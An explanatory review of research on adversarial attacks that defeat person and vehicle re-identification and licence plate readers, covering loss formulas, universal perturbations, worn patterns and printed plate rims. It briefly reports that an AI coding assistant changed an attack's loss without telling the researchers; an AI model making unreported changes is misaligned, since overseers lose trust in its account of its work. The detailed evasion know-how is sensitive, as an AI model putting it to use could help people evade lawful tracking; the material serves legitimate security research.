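Before the attack, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1.0. Afterwards the two true matches stand in places 4 and 5, and it is

(1/4 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.325

Rank-1 for this probe falls from 100% to zero. The attacker didn't have to decide which wrong van should come first.

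A score of 0.325 is the worst possible for this gallery, because only three wrong images can rank ahead of the right ones. In a gallery with thousands of wrong images, the score can fall almost to zero.

### Pushing stored images away from the probe

Bai and colleagues altered the gallery and left the probe alone. For a probe *p* and a gallery image *x*, their usual distance is

d(p, x) = ‖f(p) − f(x)‖²

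For evasion, the attacker maximises d(p, x + δ) over gallery images of the same person, with no pixel changing by more than ε. For impersonation, the attacker minimises it over images of other people, so that those images rise to the top of the list. When all embeddings have length 1, this distance equals 2 − 2s, so the objectives are the same as those for faces. The attack also uses the same repeated steps, here about six rounds of one brightness level each.

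At a perturbation size of 5/255, the average distance between a probe and its true matches rose from 0.80 to 1.42. If these are squared distances, as in the formula, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.29. In one pair of examples from the paper, the similarity of a true match fell from 0.829 to 0.105, and that of a picture of somebody else rose from 0.120 to 0.803. After an impersonation attack, a search for a woman returned pictures of men. Bai and colleagues show impersonation through examples like these and give no overall success rate.

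They also tested the altered images on networks they had not used in the attack. The table gives the mAP on Market-1501 for perturbations computed on the first network listed.

| Network doing the search | No attack | One step | Repeated | Repeated, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (used for the attack) | 77.52% | 7.05% | 0.37% | 0.76% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.21% | 33.73% | 25.12% | 22.18% |
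| DenseNet-121 | 79.08% | 36.43% | 29.42% | 25.53% |
| ResNet-50 trained on triplets | 67.86% | 30.53% | 24.11% | 21.43% |
| HACNN | 75.28% | 44.00% | 43.51% | 37.98% |
| Mancs | 82.50% | 43.49% | 34.68% | 30.90% |

On unseen networks, the momentum version removed between 50% and 72% of the original mAP. It transferred far better than Landmark Breaker, perhaps because moving an embedding in almost any direction takes it away from its true matches. Computing the perturbation on three networks together improved transfer further. The ordinary ResNet-50's mAP fell to 14.55% under an attack that used only the other three base networks, compared with 22.29% under the best attack that used a single other network.

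HACNN and Mancs, which have extra modules for focusing on parts of the body, held up better than the simpler networks, but Bai and colleagues could not say which modules were responsible. Accuracy on clean pictures is a poor guide to robustness, since HACNN scored lower on clean pictures than the three classification-trained networks above it in the table, but higher than all three under transferred attacks.

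Bai and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by computing the changes to the gallery with the same probes they later used for the search. Someone tampering with stored footage would rarely know which picture the police would search with, and would have to use another photo of the same person instead. The attack was weaker when the search ranked images by a different distance from the one the attacker had used.

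### An attack that needs only one picture

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, altered the probe instead. They sort metric attacks by the reference images, or guides, that the attacker uses. The attack increases the distance to a pushing guide, which shows the same person as the attacked image, and reduces the distance to a pulling guide, which shows someone else.

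An attacker may have no guides at all. For this case, they propose the Self Metric Attack, in which the original picture is its own pushing guide:

maximise D( f(x + δ), f(x) ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

*D* is the distance that the search uses. LowKey, the cloaking program, moves a photo's embedding away from the original in much the same way.

Moving away from the original also moves the picture away from other photos of the same person, as long as these lie close to the original. For any such photo *y*, the triangle inequality gives

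D( f(x + δ), f(y) ) ≥ D( f(x + δ), f(x) ) − D( f(x), f(y) )

If the attack moves a photo's embedding by 1.2 and the other photo's embedding was 0.3 from the starting point, the two embeddings end up at least 0.9 apart. This doesn't guarantee a change in the ranking, because the attack may push the embedding into an empty region where the true matches are far away but the embeddings of other identities are even farther.

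The calculation cannot start from the original picture. For the squared distance, the gradient is

g = 2 Jᵀ [ f(x + δ) − f(x) ]

where *J* lists how quickly each number in the embedding changes with each pixel. At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. Its sign is zero too, and the attack would stay where it was in every round. The starting point is like the bottom of a bowl, where every direction leads up but the ground itself is level.

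Bouniot and colleagues therefore add random noise, within the budget, before the first step. Very little noise is needed. For example, if a picture has one pixel and its embedding is a single number, three times the pixel's value, then changing the pixel by δ moves the embedding a squared distance of 9δ². The slope of this squared distance is 18δ, which is zero at δ = 0 and 0.018 at δ = 0.001. The attack uses only the sign of the slope, so 0.018 is enough for a full-sized step.

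### Using every picture available

If the attacker has many labelled pictures, the Furthest-Negative Attack uses them as both kinds of guide. It first averages the embeddings of each other person's pictures and finds the person whose average is furthest from the attacked picture. It then solves

maximise Σ D( f(x + δ), f(g) ) − Σ D( f(x + δ), f(h) )

The first sum is over pictures *g* of the same person, and the second is over pictures *h* of the furthest person. The attack therefore pushes the embedding out of its own cluster and pulls it toward the furthest person's, where other images will be nearer. Fawkes also targets an unusually distant person, but it only pulls the embedding toward the target.

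Bouniot and colleagues tested the attacks with a budget of 5/255 and 15 steps on two ResNet-50s, one trained by classification and the other on triplets. The attacker knew the network and could use the other probes as guides, with about four of each kind per picture. The table gives the mAP on Market-1501. "Opposite direction" is an earlier method that also needs no other pictures and pulls the embedding towards its exact opposite. "One guide" is the attack of Bai and colleagues, applied to probes.

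| Training and distance | No attack | Opposite direction | One guide | Self Metric | Furthest-Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets, Euclidean | 67.72% | 25.65% | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| Triplets, cosine | 67.22% | 63.02% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Classification, Euclidean | 76.02% | 43.73% | 3.20% | 2.34% | 0.53% |
| Classification, cosine | 77.53% | 75.65% | 0.21% | 0.26% | 0.07% |

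Some of these scores are lower than chance. Market-1501 has 19,732 gallery images. If 15 of them show the right person, returning the gallery in random order would give an average precision of about 0.12%, and ranking all 15 last would give 0.04%. Three of the four Furthest-Negative scores fall between those two values, so the true matches must have ranked close to the bottom of the list.

The differences between the three strongest attacks matter little in practice, since a search with an mAP of 2% is already useless. More importantly, the Self Metric Attack came close to the strongest results without any extra pictures, so an attacker needs little more than a copy of the network and one image. On DukeMTMC-reID, the other standard dataset, the Self Metric Attack lowered the mAP from 60–68% on clean images to 0.05–2.53%.

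The opposite-direction attack had almost no effect when the search used cosine similarity. This is likely because an embedding can get closer to its opposite just by becoming shorter, and cosine similarity ignores length.

Bouniot and colleagues also ran the pushing and pulling halves of the Furthest-Negative Attack separately. Pushing worked better until the perturbation budget reached about 5/255, after which pulling worked better. Pulling towards a randomly chosen person was always worse than pushing. From about 8/255, using several pushing guides began to help less, and larger perturbations became visible to a person. The full attack took 310 seconds for all 3,368 probes on one graphics card, or less than a tenth of a second each.

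These attacks still defeat undefended networks in recent comparisons. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and 16 attack steps. The Furthest-Negative Attack reduced mAP from 78.49% to 0.20% and rank-1 from 92.01% to 0.17%. mAP fell to 0.27% under the Self Metric Attack and 1.25% under the attack of Bai and colleagues. Several later papers describe training networks to withstand metric attacks, with partial success.

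The clean scores overstate how well the software performs, though. When Zhou and colleagues trained an undefended network on Market-1501 and tested it on DukeMTMC-reID, its mAP was only 15.08% before any attack. A network used with unfamiliar cameras may have much less accuracy to lose.

*Adversarial AI through Frequency-Domain Imperceptible Attack on Person Re-Identification* (Sattar, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that alters an image's frequency components, which represent its broad gradations and fine detail, instead of individual pixels. The attack moves the probe away from a true match and towards a wrong one, much like a Furthest-Negative Attack with one guide of each kind. Its best version on Market-1501 reduced a ResNet-50's mAP to 3.96%. The attack limits the change to each frequency component, so this figure is not directly comparable with those for a pixel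 limit of 5/255.

All of these experiments edit image files, so a real attacker, such as an insider or a hacker, would need access to the stored gallery or to the probe image after the camera had recorded it.

### What makes cars different

These formulas work on any network that turns an image into an embedding, whether the image shows a person or a car. The results may differ for cars, because telling cars apart relies on different visual details than telling people apart.

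The small details that distinguish two cars of the same model and colour are often hard for people to spot, according to *AI Oriented Large-Scale Video Management for Smart City* (2017). *Vision-based Vehicle Re-identification in Bridge Scenario using Flock Similarity* (2024) lists other information that developers add to improve accuracy, including the direction the vehicle faces, its colour and model, and the place and time of each sighting.

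Lookalikes should make the first result easier to change. If the true match is 0.50 from the probe and another car of the same model is 0.55 away, the attacker only has to close a gap of 0.05. For a pedestrian in distinctive clothes, the next most similar person might be much further away.

Viewpoint complicates the attack. A person's coat looks broadly similar from the front and the back, but *A survey of advances in vision-based vehicle re-identification* (2019) explains that two different vehicles seen from the same side can look more alike than one vehicle seen from two sides. Networks learn to place the front and rear views of a car close together, but those views share less detail than the front and rear views of a person.

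This weakens the reasoning behind the Self Metric Attack. Suppose the probe shows the front of a car, another front view lies 0.3 away and a rear view lies 0.9 away. If the attack moves the probe's embedding by 1.2, the triangle inequality guarantees a distance of at least 0.9 to the front view but only 0.3 to the rear view. The embedding could even move towards the rear view. Guides showing the car from several sides would give the attacker a better direction. But the rear view probably ranked low already, so the attacker may get most of the possible benefit from pushing the front view down the ranking.

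The camera's location and the time of the recording could protect a search more than any detail of the car's appearance, because changing the pixels does not change them. If the software rules out cars that could not have driven from one camera to the other in the time available, it might reduce a gallery of thousands to five candidates. In the white van example, the worst attack on such a gallery still left both true matches on a list short enough for an officer to check by eye.

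### The few tests on vehicles

*Adversarial Attacks on Vehicle Re-Identification* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) compared several metric attacks on a vehicle re-ID network called baselineNet, using the VeRi-776 dataset. It also proposed a new one, the Average Furthest-Negative Attack, and found that it gave better results than the others in less computing time. This is direct evidence that metric attacks also work on vehicle re-ID, but the study covered only one network and one dataset, so the ranking of the attacks may not hold elsewhere.

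Yu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that few researchers had studied the security of vehicle re-ID, and that has hardly changed. Their paper appears to be almost the only published work that measures a digital evasion attack on a standard vehicle benchmark. *Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* (2024) uses perturbed images from VeRi-776, but it studies how to recover deliberately disguised gallery images, not how to avoid a match.

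More often, researchers test on people and expect the result to carry over. In *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025), Bian, Liu and colleagues train a network to generate perturbations that disrupt a person's visible attributes. They write that the method "can be migrated" to vehicle re-ID by changing the text prompts, but they report no test on vehicles. The prompts they tested describe upper and lower clothing, hair, shoes and bags. A version for cars would need prompts that describe the features distinguishing vehicles of the same model, which are much harder to put into words.

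The near-zero scores at 5/255, the success of the Self Metric Attack without other pictures, and the rates of transfer between networks were all measured on images of pedestrians. The mathematics gives good reason to expect an undefended vehicle network to be vulnerable too, but it does not predict how far the scores would drop or whether cars are easier or harder to hide than people.

Experiments on CARS196, a dataset of 196 car models, are a little closer to vehicle re-ID. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) trains networks on 98 of the models and attacks them on the other 98, so, as in re-ID, the networks must match classes that were not in their training data. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) found that networks trained in the ordinary way were less robust on CARS196 than on VisualPhish, another of its datasets. But CARS196 counts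 two different cars of the same model as a correct match, whereas a re-ID network has to tell them apart. Neither study measures how an attack affects a network's ability to do this.

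## Universal perturbations and worn patterns against unseen re-identification systems

The strongest attacks on re-ID distances compute a separate perturbation for each picture, using a copy of the network that will run the search. Someone avoiding a city's cameras seldom has that copy, and usually doesn't know which network the operator runs, which pictures its developers trained it on, or which frame an officer will choose as the probe.

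Researchers test these gaps separately. In a cross-model test, the target network and the attacker's substitute share training data but differ in design. In a cross-dataset test, they share a design but are trained on data from different cameras, streets and people. A real system would normally differ from the substitute in both ways.

The usual score is the drop rate, which is the share of the original mAP that the attack removes:

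drop rate = (mAP before − mAP after) / mAP before

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a drop rate of 75%. Dividing by the starting accuracy makes it easier to compare networks that start at different levels, but the resulting rate doesn't show how much accuracy remains. A network that falls from 90% to 30% has the same drop rate as one that falls from 45% to 15%, although its remaining accuracy is twice as high.

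### One perturbation for every picture

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack*, computed a single perturbation *u* that an attacker can add to any probe. Their method, MUAP (more universal adversarial perturbation), minimises

AP(q + u) + λ · Σ [ (horizontal difference)² + (vertical difference)² ]

over a set of 800 training pictures *q*, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 of its 255 steps. The differences are between neighbouring pixels of the altered picture.

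The first term is the average precision of the search. It depends only on the order of the results, which a tiny change in distance usually doesn't alter, so it has no useful gradient. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the ranked list with a histogram of distances. If the bins are 0.1 apart, a gallery image at a distance of 0.73 counts as 0.7 of an image in the 0.7 bin and 0.3 in the 0.8 bin. Any small change in distance shifts these shares, which gives the attacker a usable gradient.

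The second term keeps the altered picture about as smooth as an ordinary photograph. Because it doesn't depend on the network, it should discourage patterns that exploit the peculiarities of one design. The table gives the drop rates on Market-1501 for perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. The unseen design is DenseNet-121, and in the cross-dataset tests the substitute model was trained on another dataset, MSMT17.

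| What was new to the attacker | Without the smoothness term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.39% | 93.16% |
| Training data | 83.70% | 80.35% |
| Network design | 40.47% | 87.97% |
| Both | 29.57% | 82.93% |

Without the smoothness term, a new network design weakened the attack far more than new training data did. Adding the term weakened the attack by six points on the known network but more than doubled the drop rate on the unseen design.

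Ding and colleagues also attacked st-ReID, which combines appearance with the time and place of each sighting. Its mAP on DukeMTMC-reID fell from 83.72% to 10.51% under a perturbation computed on a different system. The time and place data therefore gave this system little protection, though a stricter filter that discards every physically impossible match might do better.

### A generator that reverses the ranking

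A universal perturbation ignores what is in the picture. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, instead trained a generator, a network that takes a photo and produces noise to suit it. Training requires a substitute network, but the finished generator handles a new photo in one pass. Its main training loss is

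L = max( D_far − D_near + m, 0 )

Here D_far is the squared distance from the altered picture to the furthest picture of another person in the training batch, and D_near is the squared distance to the nearest picture of the same person. The loss reaches zero only when every picture of another person is closer to the altered picture than any picture of the same person is, by at least a margin *m*. This reverses the triplet training that many recognisers use. A second network learns to tell altered pictures from originals, which pushes the generator towards less visible noise.

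The best-known result is for AlignedReID, whose rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 fell from 91.8% to 1.4%. The attacker knew the network and had a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice that of many later tests. With a limit of 10/255, accuracy fell only to 24.4%.

The attack was weaker when transferred to other networks or datasets, but it still substantially reduced accuracy. Noise from the generator trained against AlignedReID reduced the rank-1 accuracy of three other networks on Market-1501 from around 90% to 14.8%, 17.0% and 31.7%. When the network design stayed the same but the dataset changed, rank-1 accuracy under attack ranged from 4.9% to 35.1%, depending on the pair of datasets.

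Wang and colleagues also limited how many pixels the generator could change. The generator mostly chose pixels on the upper body, which suggests that a shirt is a sensible place for a worn pattern. With stronger noise, AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy was 8.2% when one pixel in 16 was changed and 59.4% when one in 32 was changed.

The team found no public re-ID service to attack, so they tried a Baidu service that describes people's clothing and belongings. It reported no backpack in several altered photos of people wearing one. The perturbation budgets ranged from 20/255 to 40/255, and the paper shows only a few examples, so this is weak evidence about deployed systems.

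MTGA (meta transferable generative attack), a 2024 method, simulates transfer to unseen systems while training its generator. Each round adjusts the generator against one combination of network and dataset, tests it on a different combination, and uses both results to update it. The method also erases random parts of the perturbation so that the generator cannot rely on disturbing the few regions that one network weights most heavily.

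### Attacking descriptions of clothing

AP-Attack, a 2025 method from Bian and colleagues, uses CLIP, which places images and captions in the same embedding space, to look for features that many networks share. Five small networks each turn a photo into a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in a caption about the person. Each list represents one attribute, such as the hairstyle or the shoes.

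The team then trained a generator to change all five. If S is the word for an attribute in the original photo, S′ the word after the attack, and Sⁿ the least similar word from the other photos in the batch, the loss for that attribute is

max( ‖S′ − Sⁿ‖ − ‖S′ − S‖ + α, 0 )

Each word therefore moves away from its original meaning and towards a very different one. A similar loss does the same to the embedding in an ordinary substitute network.

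Bian and colleagues retrained several earlier attacks on the same substitute model, using DukeMTMC-reID as training data and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the drop rates, calculated from the average mAP of the target networks.

| Attack | Unseen data, same design | Unseen designs, same data | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttack | 93.5% | 24.6% | 22.3% |
| Mis-ranking | 68.7% | 73.1% | 43.8% |
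| MUAP | 81.9% | 69.4% | 48.1% |
| PDCL-Attack | 88.3% | 70.8% | 49.5% |
| AP-Attack | 89.9% | 89.4% | 72.4% |

Transfer to new data and transfer to new network designs need separate tests, because MetaAttack, which trains on several datasets, was the best attack on the first and the worst on the second. The comparison used only MetaAttack's additive noise, not its colour changes. MUAP's 48.1% is much lower than the 82.93% in its own paper, probably because this test used a smaller perturbation budget, another source dataset and eight varied target networks.

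In the last column, AP-Attack has an advantage of 22.9 percentage points in drop rate over PDCL-Attack, which also uses CLIP. PDCL-Attack reduced average mAP from 76.7% to 38.7%, and AP-Attack reduced it to 21.2%. The comparison doesn't include MTGA.

The five attributes account for only part of the improvement. The same generator achieved a drop rate of 40.3% with the substitute network alone. Adding CLIP's general image features raised it to 63.6%, using one description of the whole person raised it to 66.2%, and separating the attributes raised it to 72.4%. The CLIP model had been adapted to re-ID on DukeMTMC-reID, so much of the gain may come from attacking two re-ID networks of different designs at once, which also helps attacks on faces to transfer.

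Many searches still succeed under even the best of these attacks. TransReID, which uses the newer transformer design, kept an mAP of 38.0% when both the model and the data were unseen. CLIP-ReID, trained on Market-1501, still ranked the right person first in 40.8% of searches, down from 95.5%.

### Attacks across visible and infrared cameras

Many surveillance cameras switch to infrared at night and produce grey pictures. A network that matches these with daytime pictures cannot rely on the colour of a coat, so a perturbation that mainly disrupts colour affects little of what the network uses.

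Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, designed one perturbation for both visible and infrared images. Their program adds the perturbation to a batch of visible images and updates it using the gradient, then adds the updated perturbation to infrared images and updates it again. The program also uses momentum and randomly turns some images grey to reduce the difference between the two types.

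On the SYSU dataset, a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 lowered the rank-1 accuracy of a known network, AGW, from 47.50% to 1.11% when searching infrared pictures with a visible probe, and from 54.17% to 1.31% in the other direction. It also transferred well to a second network, DDAG, reducing its mAP to 3.41%, compared with 1.84% for a perturbation computed on DDAG itself.

A later test with both the network and the data unseen gave much weaker results. In *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same attack and measured drop rates of 30.1% with visible probes and 51.0% with infrared ones. For the infrared pictures, they had to average the attack's three colour channels into one, which may have weakened it. MUAP, designed for visible pictures only, achieved 15.8% with visible probes.

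Their method trains separate generators for visible, near-infrared and thermal pictures. The substitute network has a branch for each type, and the attack feeds visible pictures into the infrared branch and infrared pictures into the visible one. The features that survive this swap are probably the ones that both types share, so the generators learn to damage those. The swap raised the drop rate for visible probes from 10.4% to 24.1%. The finished method reached 24.4% with visible probes and 49.0% with infrared ones, slightly below the attack of Gong and colleagues. Its advantage is that it also works on systems that combine all three types of picture, where the drop rate was 62.7%. Only one dataset of that kind was available, so this last result was tested on unseen networks but not on unseen data.

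All of these attacks edit image files. A worn pattern would face an extra problem, because a dye's colour in daylight does not determine its brightness in infrared. A pattern that works in daylight could look faint or different in infrared at night.

### A shirt that fails to match itself

A worn pattern passes every camera with its wearer, so it appears in both the probe and gallery images. This makes evasion harder, because a bold pattern gives the network another feature to match.

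Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, dealt with this by exploiting the differences between cameras. Each camera has its own angle, light and colour balance, so the same print looks slightly different in each. Their program looks for a print that the network will interpret differently from one camera to the next. It starts with photos of the wearer taken from every camera position, at various distances and angles, and draws them in threes. In each set, *x* and *x⁺* come from the same camera and *x⁻* comes from another. With the pattern *p* added to all three, the program minimises

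E[ s(x, x⁻) − β · s(x, x⁺) ] + κ · TV(p)

where *s* is the network's similarity score. The first term makes pictures from different cameras less alike. The second keeps pictures from one camera alike, so that the wearer's pictures form a separate cluster for each camera. Total variation smooths the print. For impersonation, the program also rewards similarity between the wearer and photos of the target.

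The program bends the pattern to match each view, randomly blurs the pictures or changes their brightness, and avoids colours that print badly. It also confines the pattern to a shape that could pass for a logo or graffiti on a shirt.

Wang and colleagues tested printed patterns on five people in front of three cameras, at 14 positions between about 4 and 10 metres away. They report that rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to 27.1% when the patterns were used for evasion. However, the 87.9% comes from a different test, on ordinary pictures of 30 people. The network evidently recognised all five wearers without the pattern, because at each position the rank-1 accuracy with the pattern and the drop that the paper attributes to it add up to 100%. The listed accuracies with the pattern also average about 26%, not 27.1%. A like-for-like comparison therefore gives a somewhat larger drop than the one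 reported.

Impersonation succeeded at rank-1 in 47.1% of cases, with an mAP of 67.9% for finding the target. The team tested impersonation and evasion on different networks, so the results don't show how much harder impersonation is.

Every rank-1 figure for a single position is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each of the five wearers counted once, although the team ran 100 searches per position. This makes the results for individual positions unreliable. Impersonation worked for 80% of wearers at 5.3 metres, for none at 6.3 metres and for 80% at 7.2 metres. Evasion was weakest at two of the more distant positions, where the network still matched 60% and 80% of wearers. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak evasion to the distance and the steep angle.

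The attack was also weaker when printed. When the team edited the pattern into pictures it hadn't been computed on, the same network's rank-1 was only 4.2%. In the printed test, the average similarity between pictures of the same wearer fell by just 0.144, to 0.692. That was enough to move the wearer down the list in a gallery with many other people, but the match might return to the top in a small gallery.

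Wang and colleagues' attack works on unseen pictures and positions, but not on an unseen system. The wearer has to know the network's inner workings and photograph themselves from beside each surveillance camera. The researchers left attacks on unknown networks to future work.

### The Cranfield patches

Claudel, Guo and Xing tested patches on an unseen network in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (March 2026), a Cranfield University study supported by Bedfordshire Police. They trained a generator that takes a picture of the attacker and, for impersonation, a picture of the target. The generator produces a patch in one pass, so it doesn't need retraining for each new target.

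For evasion, training minimises the similarity between the patched and original pictures. For impersonation, it also increases the patched picture's similarity to the target. The program places each patch at a random location and applies random warping and blur.

These patches have harsh textures that would attract attention, so the team also made a natural-looking version with a latent diffusion model. Such a model generates images as compressed code, which a decoder turns into a picture. The attack adds a calculated change to the code and leaves the decoder unchanged, so the result still resembles an ordinary image.

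The evasion test used Market-1501. The known network was OSNet, a small network designed for re-ID, and the unseen one was a ResNet-50.

| Patch | mAP, known network | First result correct, known | mAP, unseen network | First result correct, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 72% | 97% |
| Random | 75% | 98% | 68% | 96% |
| Optimised | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Natural-looking | 5% | 9.2% | 43% | 87% |

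The optimised patch worked almost as well on the unseen network as on the known one, which is unusually good transfer. But the ResNet-50 had been trained on the same pictures as OSNet, with the same objectives, so the experiment tested transfer only between models. The team also suggests using a ResNet-50 for the part of the generator that reads the input pictures, which may have made the target less unfamiliar. They report an mAP of 0.3% on DukeMTMC-reID too, but don't give separate results for the known and unseen networks.

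The patch became much less effective when Claudel and colleagues made it three times smaller, with the mAP rising from 0.3% to as much as 60%.

In the impersonation tests on faces, a patch succeeded if the similarity to the target passed a set threshold. Patches succeeded in 54% of cases with a ResNet-50 and 27% with FaceNet. The FaceNet result is more informative, because the ResNet-50 already gave unrelated faces an average similarity of 0.68. On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48 but only lowered the similarity to the attacker's own face from 0.75 to 0.69, so patched faces were still closer to the attacker than to the target on average. The paper's table ranks the method above AdvHat (4.7%) and adversarial glasses (9.1%), although its conclusion describes the performance as slightly below the best existing methods.

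The team added every patch digitally and left printed tests to future work. A printed patch would have to work despite folds, distance and changing light, as advPattern's did. It would also appear in the gallery pictures, whereas the Cranfield method adds the patch to the probe. In the study's activation maps, which show where a network responds most strongly, nearly all of the response was to the patch rather than the rest of the face. If the same happened in every picture of the wearer, those pictures might match one another because of the patch.

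### Looking natural and transferring

The natural-looking patch worked well on the known network but lost most of its effect on the unseen one. Its drop rate there was 40%, compared with 99% for the harsh version, and the search still put the right person first 87% of the time. With a random patch, that figure was 96%, so the calculated design accounted for nine of the ten points lost. Claudel and colleagues argue that the need to look natural leaves less room for features that would transfer.

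MUAP's results complicate this explanation, since making its altered pictures smoother and more like photographs greatly improved transfer. But MUAP's smoothness term removes fine speckle, which may affect mainly the network it was computed on, while the diffusion model also restricts the large shapes and strong contrasts that might disturb many networks. If so, a smooth but conspicuous pattern should transfer better than one that looks like an ordinary picture. The pattern in advPattern, with bold colours inside a plausible logo, falls between the two, but it wasn't tested on a second network.

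It is not yet known how these results carry over to vehicles. The re-ID tests of MUAP, mis-ranking, AP-Attack, the infrared attacks and advPattern all used pictures of people, and the Cranfield tests used people and faces. An attacker would at least have to recompute the patterns, because MUAP's smoother perturbations contain a faint human silhouette. A rigid car door should hold a printed pattern better than a creased shirt does, but a camera filming the car from the front or rear may not capture it.

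## Wraps, plate frames and other attacks on road cameras

A police road camera can identify a car without matching it to another picture. Its software may detect the vehicle, read its plate and describe its body as separate tasks, so an attack on one can leave the others working. If the plate reader fails, the system may still record the time, the place and a picture of a red pickup with a ladder rack. The operator can lose more information if vehicle detection fails, because a camera that saves pictures only when it detects a vehicle will have no picture to analyze.

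### What a camera records besides the plate

Flock Safety, an American company that sells automatic licence plate readers to police departments, calls its description of a vehicle's body a "Vehicle Fingerprint". *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a 2024 presentation in which Flock promoted the feature for cases where police don't have a full plate number. According to the account, officers can search for decals, bumper stickers, roof and rear racks, and temporary or unusual state plates. They can also search for vehicles that seem to be travelling together. *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (Carscoops, 2026) adds make, model, colour, body style and visible damage to the searchable details.

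Suppose a witness remembers a green estate car with a roof box and a sticker on the rear window, but nothing of the plate. An officer can search for those features and look through the matching photos. Making the software misread the plate doesn't stop this search. It may not hide the number either, since most recent plate attacks leave the characters legible to people, and the officer can read them from the photo.

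Neither description of the Vehicle Fingerprint mentions learned re-ID embeddings, so it is unclear whether Flock uses them. Software can instead store "white", "van" and "roof rack" as ordinary labels and search for those. A metric attack moves the embedding of a picture of the van away from the embeddings of other pictures of it, but a label search would still find the van if the labels stayed the same. Removing the roof rack might help more against a label search than a calculated pattern would. An unusual plate frame or a bold wrap could become another feature to search for.

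### Mud, light and printed plates

Plate readers usually find the plate with a detector, then read its characters with a second network. Most published attacks target the reading stage.

*Spot Evasion Attacks* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on plate readers using spots that imitate mud. The team chose mud because police would find it hard to prove that a driver had put it there deliberately. They fixed a spot's colour in advance and used a genetic algorithm to search only for the position where it would make a network mistake one character for another, such as a D for a B. The algorithm tries a batch of positions, keeps and recombines the best, and repeats. The team computed the positions on a substitute network trained on public plate images, and report that the spots fooled HyperLPR, a popular reader of Chinese plates, more than 93% of the time.

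Few of these attacks have been tested on a real camera. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) compares six earlier attacks, including this one. Three altered the picture after the camera had taken it, which a driver cannot do. The comparison gives a physical success rate for only one of the six, in which Zha and colleagues fixed an electronic device near the plate to shine spots of light on it. This made the plate reader output a chosen false number in 91.4% of cases. Zhang and colleagues put a patterned rim around the plate to hide it from the detector. They reported 95.6% success on edited images but tested the physical version with a single picture taken in ideal conditions.

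Newer projects have appeared outside the research literature. Carscoops describes a clear sticker from the journalist Benn Jordan that leaves the plate legible to people but scrambles the software's reading. The article gives no success rate. The Blaze reports on a grey pattern for plate frames by the researcher Max Harari, intended to stop the software from detecting the plate.

Other attacks target the database instead of hiding a car. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes clothing by the designer Kate Rose, shown at the hacker conference Def Con, with prints that resemble number plates. One spells out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution in the style of an old California plate. A camera system that reads the shirt as a plate records a false entry, but the wearer's own car remains as easy to track as before.

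### A printed rim that attacks both stages

Kalidasu and Ganapathy wanted to know what an attacker with little money or expertise could achieve. Their attack, SPAR, is a printed poster mounted between the plate and the car, so a patterned rim shows around the plate without covering any of it. They designed it to comply with Texas law. They targeted fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, with full access to its weights.

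Their program attacked the detector and the character reader together. For the detector, it minimised

L = −overlap / confidence

The overlap is the area shared by the detector's box and the combined plate and rim, divided by the total area the two cover. For example, an overlap of 0.5 and a detector confidence of 0.9 give a loss of −0.56. If the rim raises the overlap to 0.8 and lowers the confidence to 0.6, the loss falls to −1.33, which is better for the attacker.

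Enlarging the box can help hide a plate because the character reader receives only what is inside the box, so the rim can affect the reading only if the detector includes it. If the detector's confidence falls far enough, it reports no plate and the reader receives nothing.

For the reading stage, the program pushed the character probabilities towards a chosen false number. The team made one rim for disruption, using a random false number, and another for impersonation, using a number that differed from the real one in only two characters. This made the impersonation much easier than imitating an arbitrary plate.

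The training set had only 240 photographs of the car. The program warped the rim in each one to match the angle of the plate, varied its brightness and applied a total variation penalty. On edited pictures, the finished disruption rim removed 72.5% of correct reads. By the paper's figures, a rim made without the penalty would have removed about 45%, and one made without the warping about 43%. Impersonation almost completely failed without the penalty.

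The attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing. Two commercial AI assistants, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code and suggested the warping and the penalty. Researchers had long used both in other patch attacks, but nobody had applied them to plate readers. The assistants needed some supervision, since one added a standard adjustment to the loss without telling the researchers.

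For the physical tests, the team photographed the car with a phone from up to 15 metres away and up to 6 metres to either side, in four kinds of light. They also photographed it from different heights with a drone in full sun. The table combines the results from all these conditions and compares them with the results from the edited pictures.

| Test | Correct reads lost, disruption rim | Correct reads lost, impersonation rim | Read as the chosen false plate |
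|---|---|---|---|
| Rim edited into pictures | 72.5% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| Printed rim | 49.2% | 39.8% | 13.8% |

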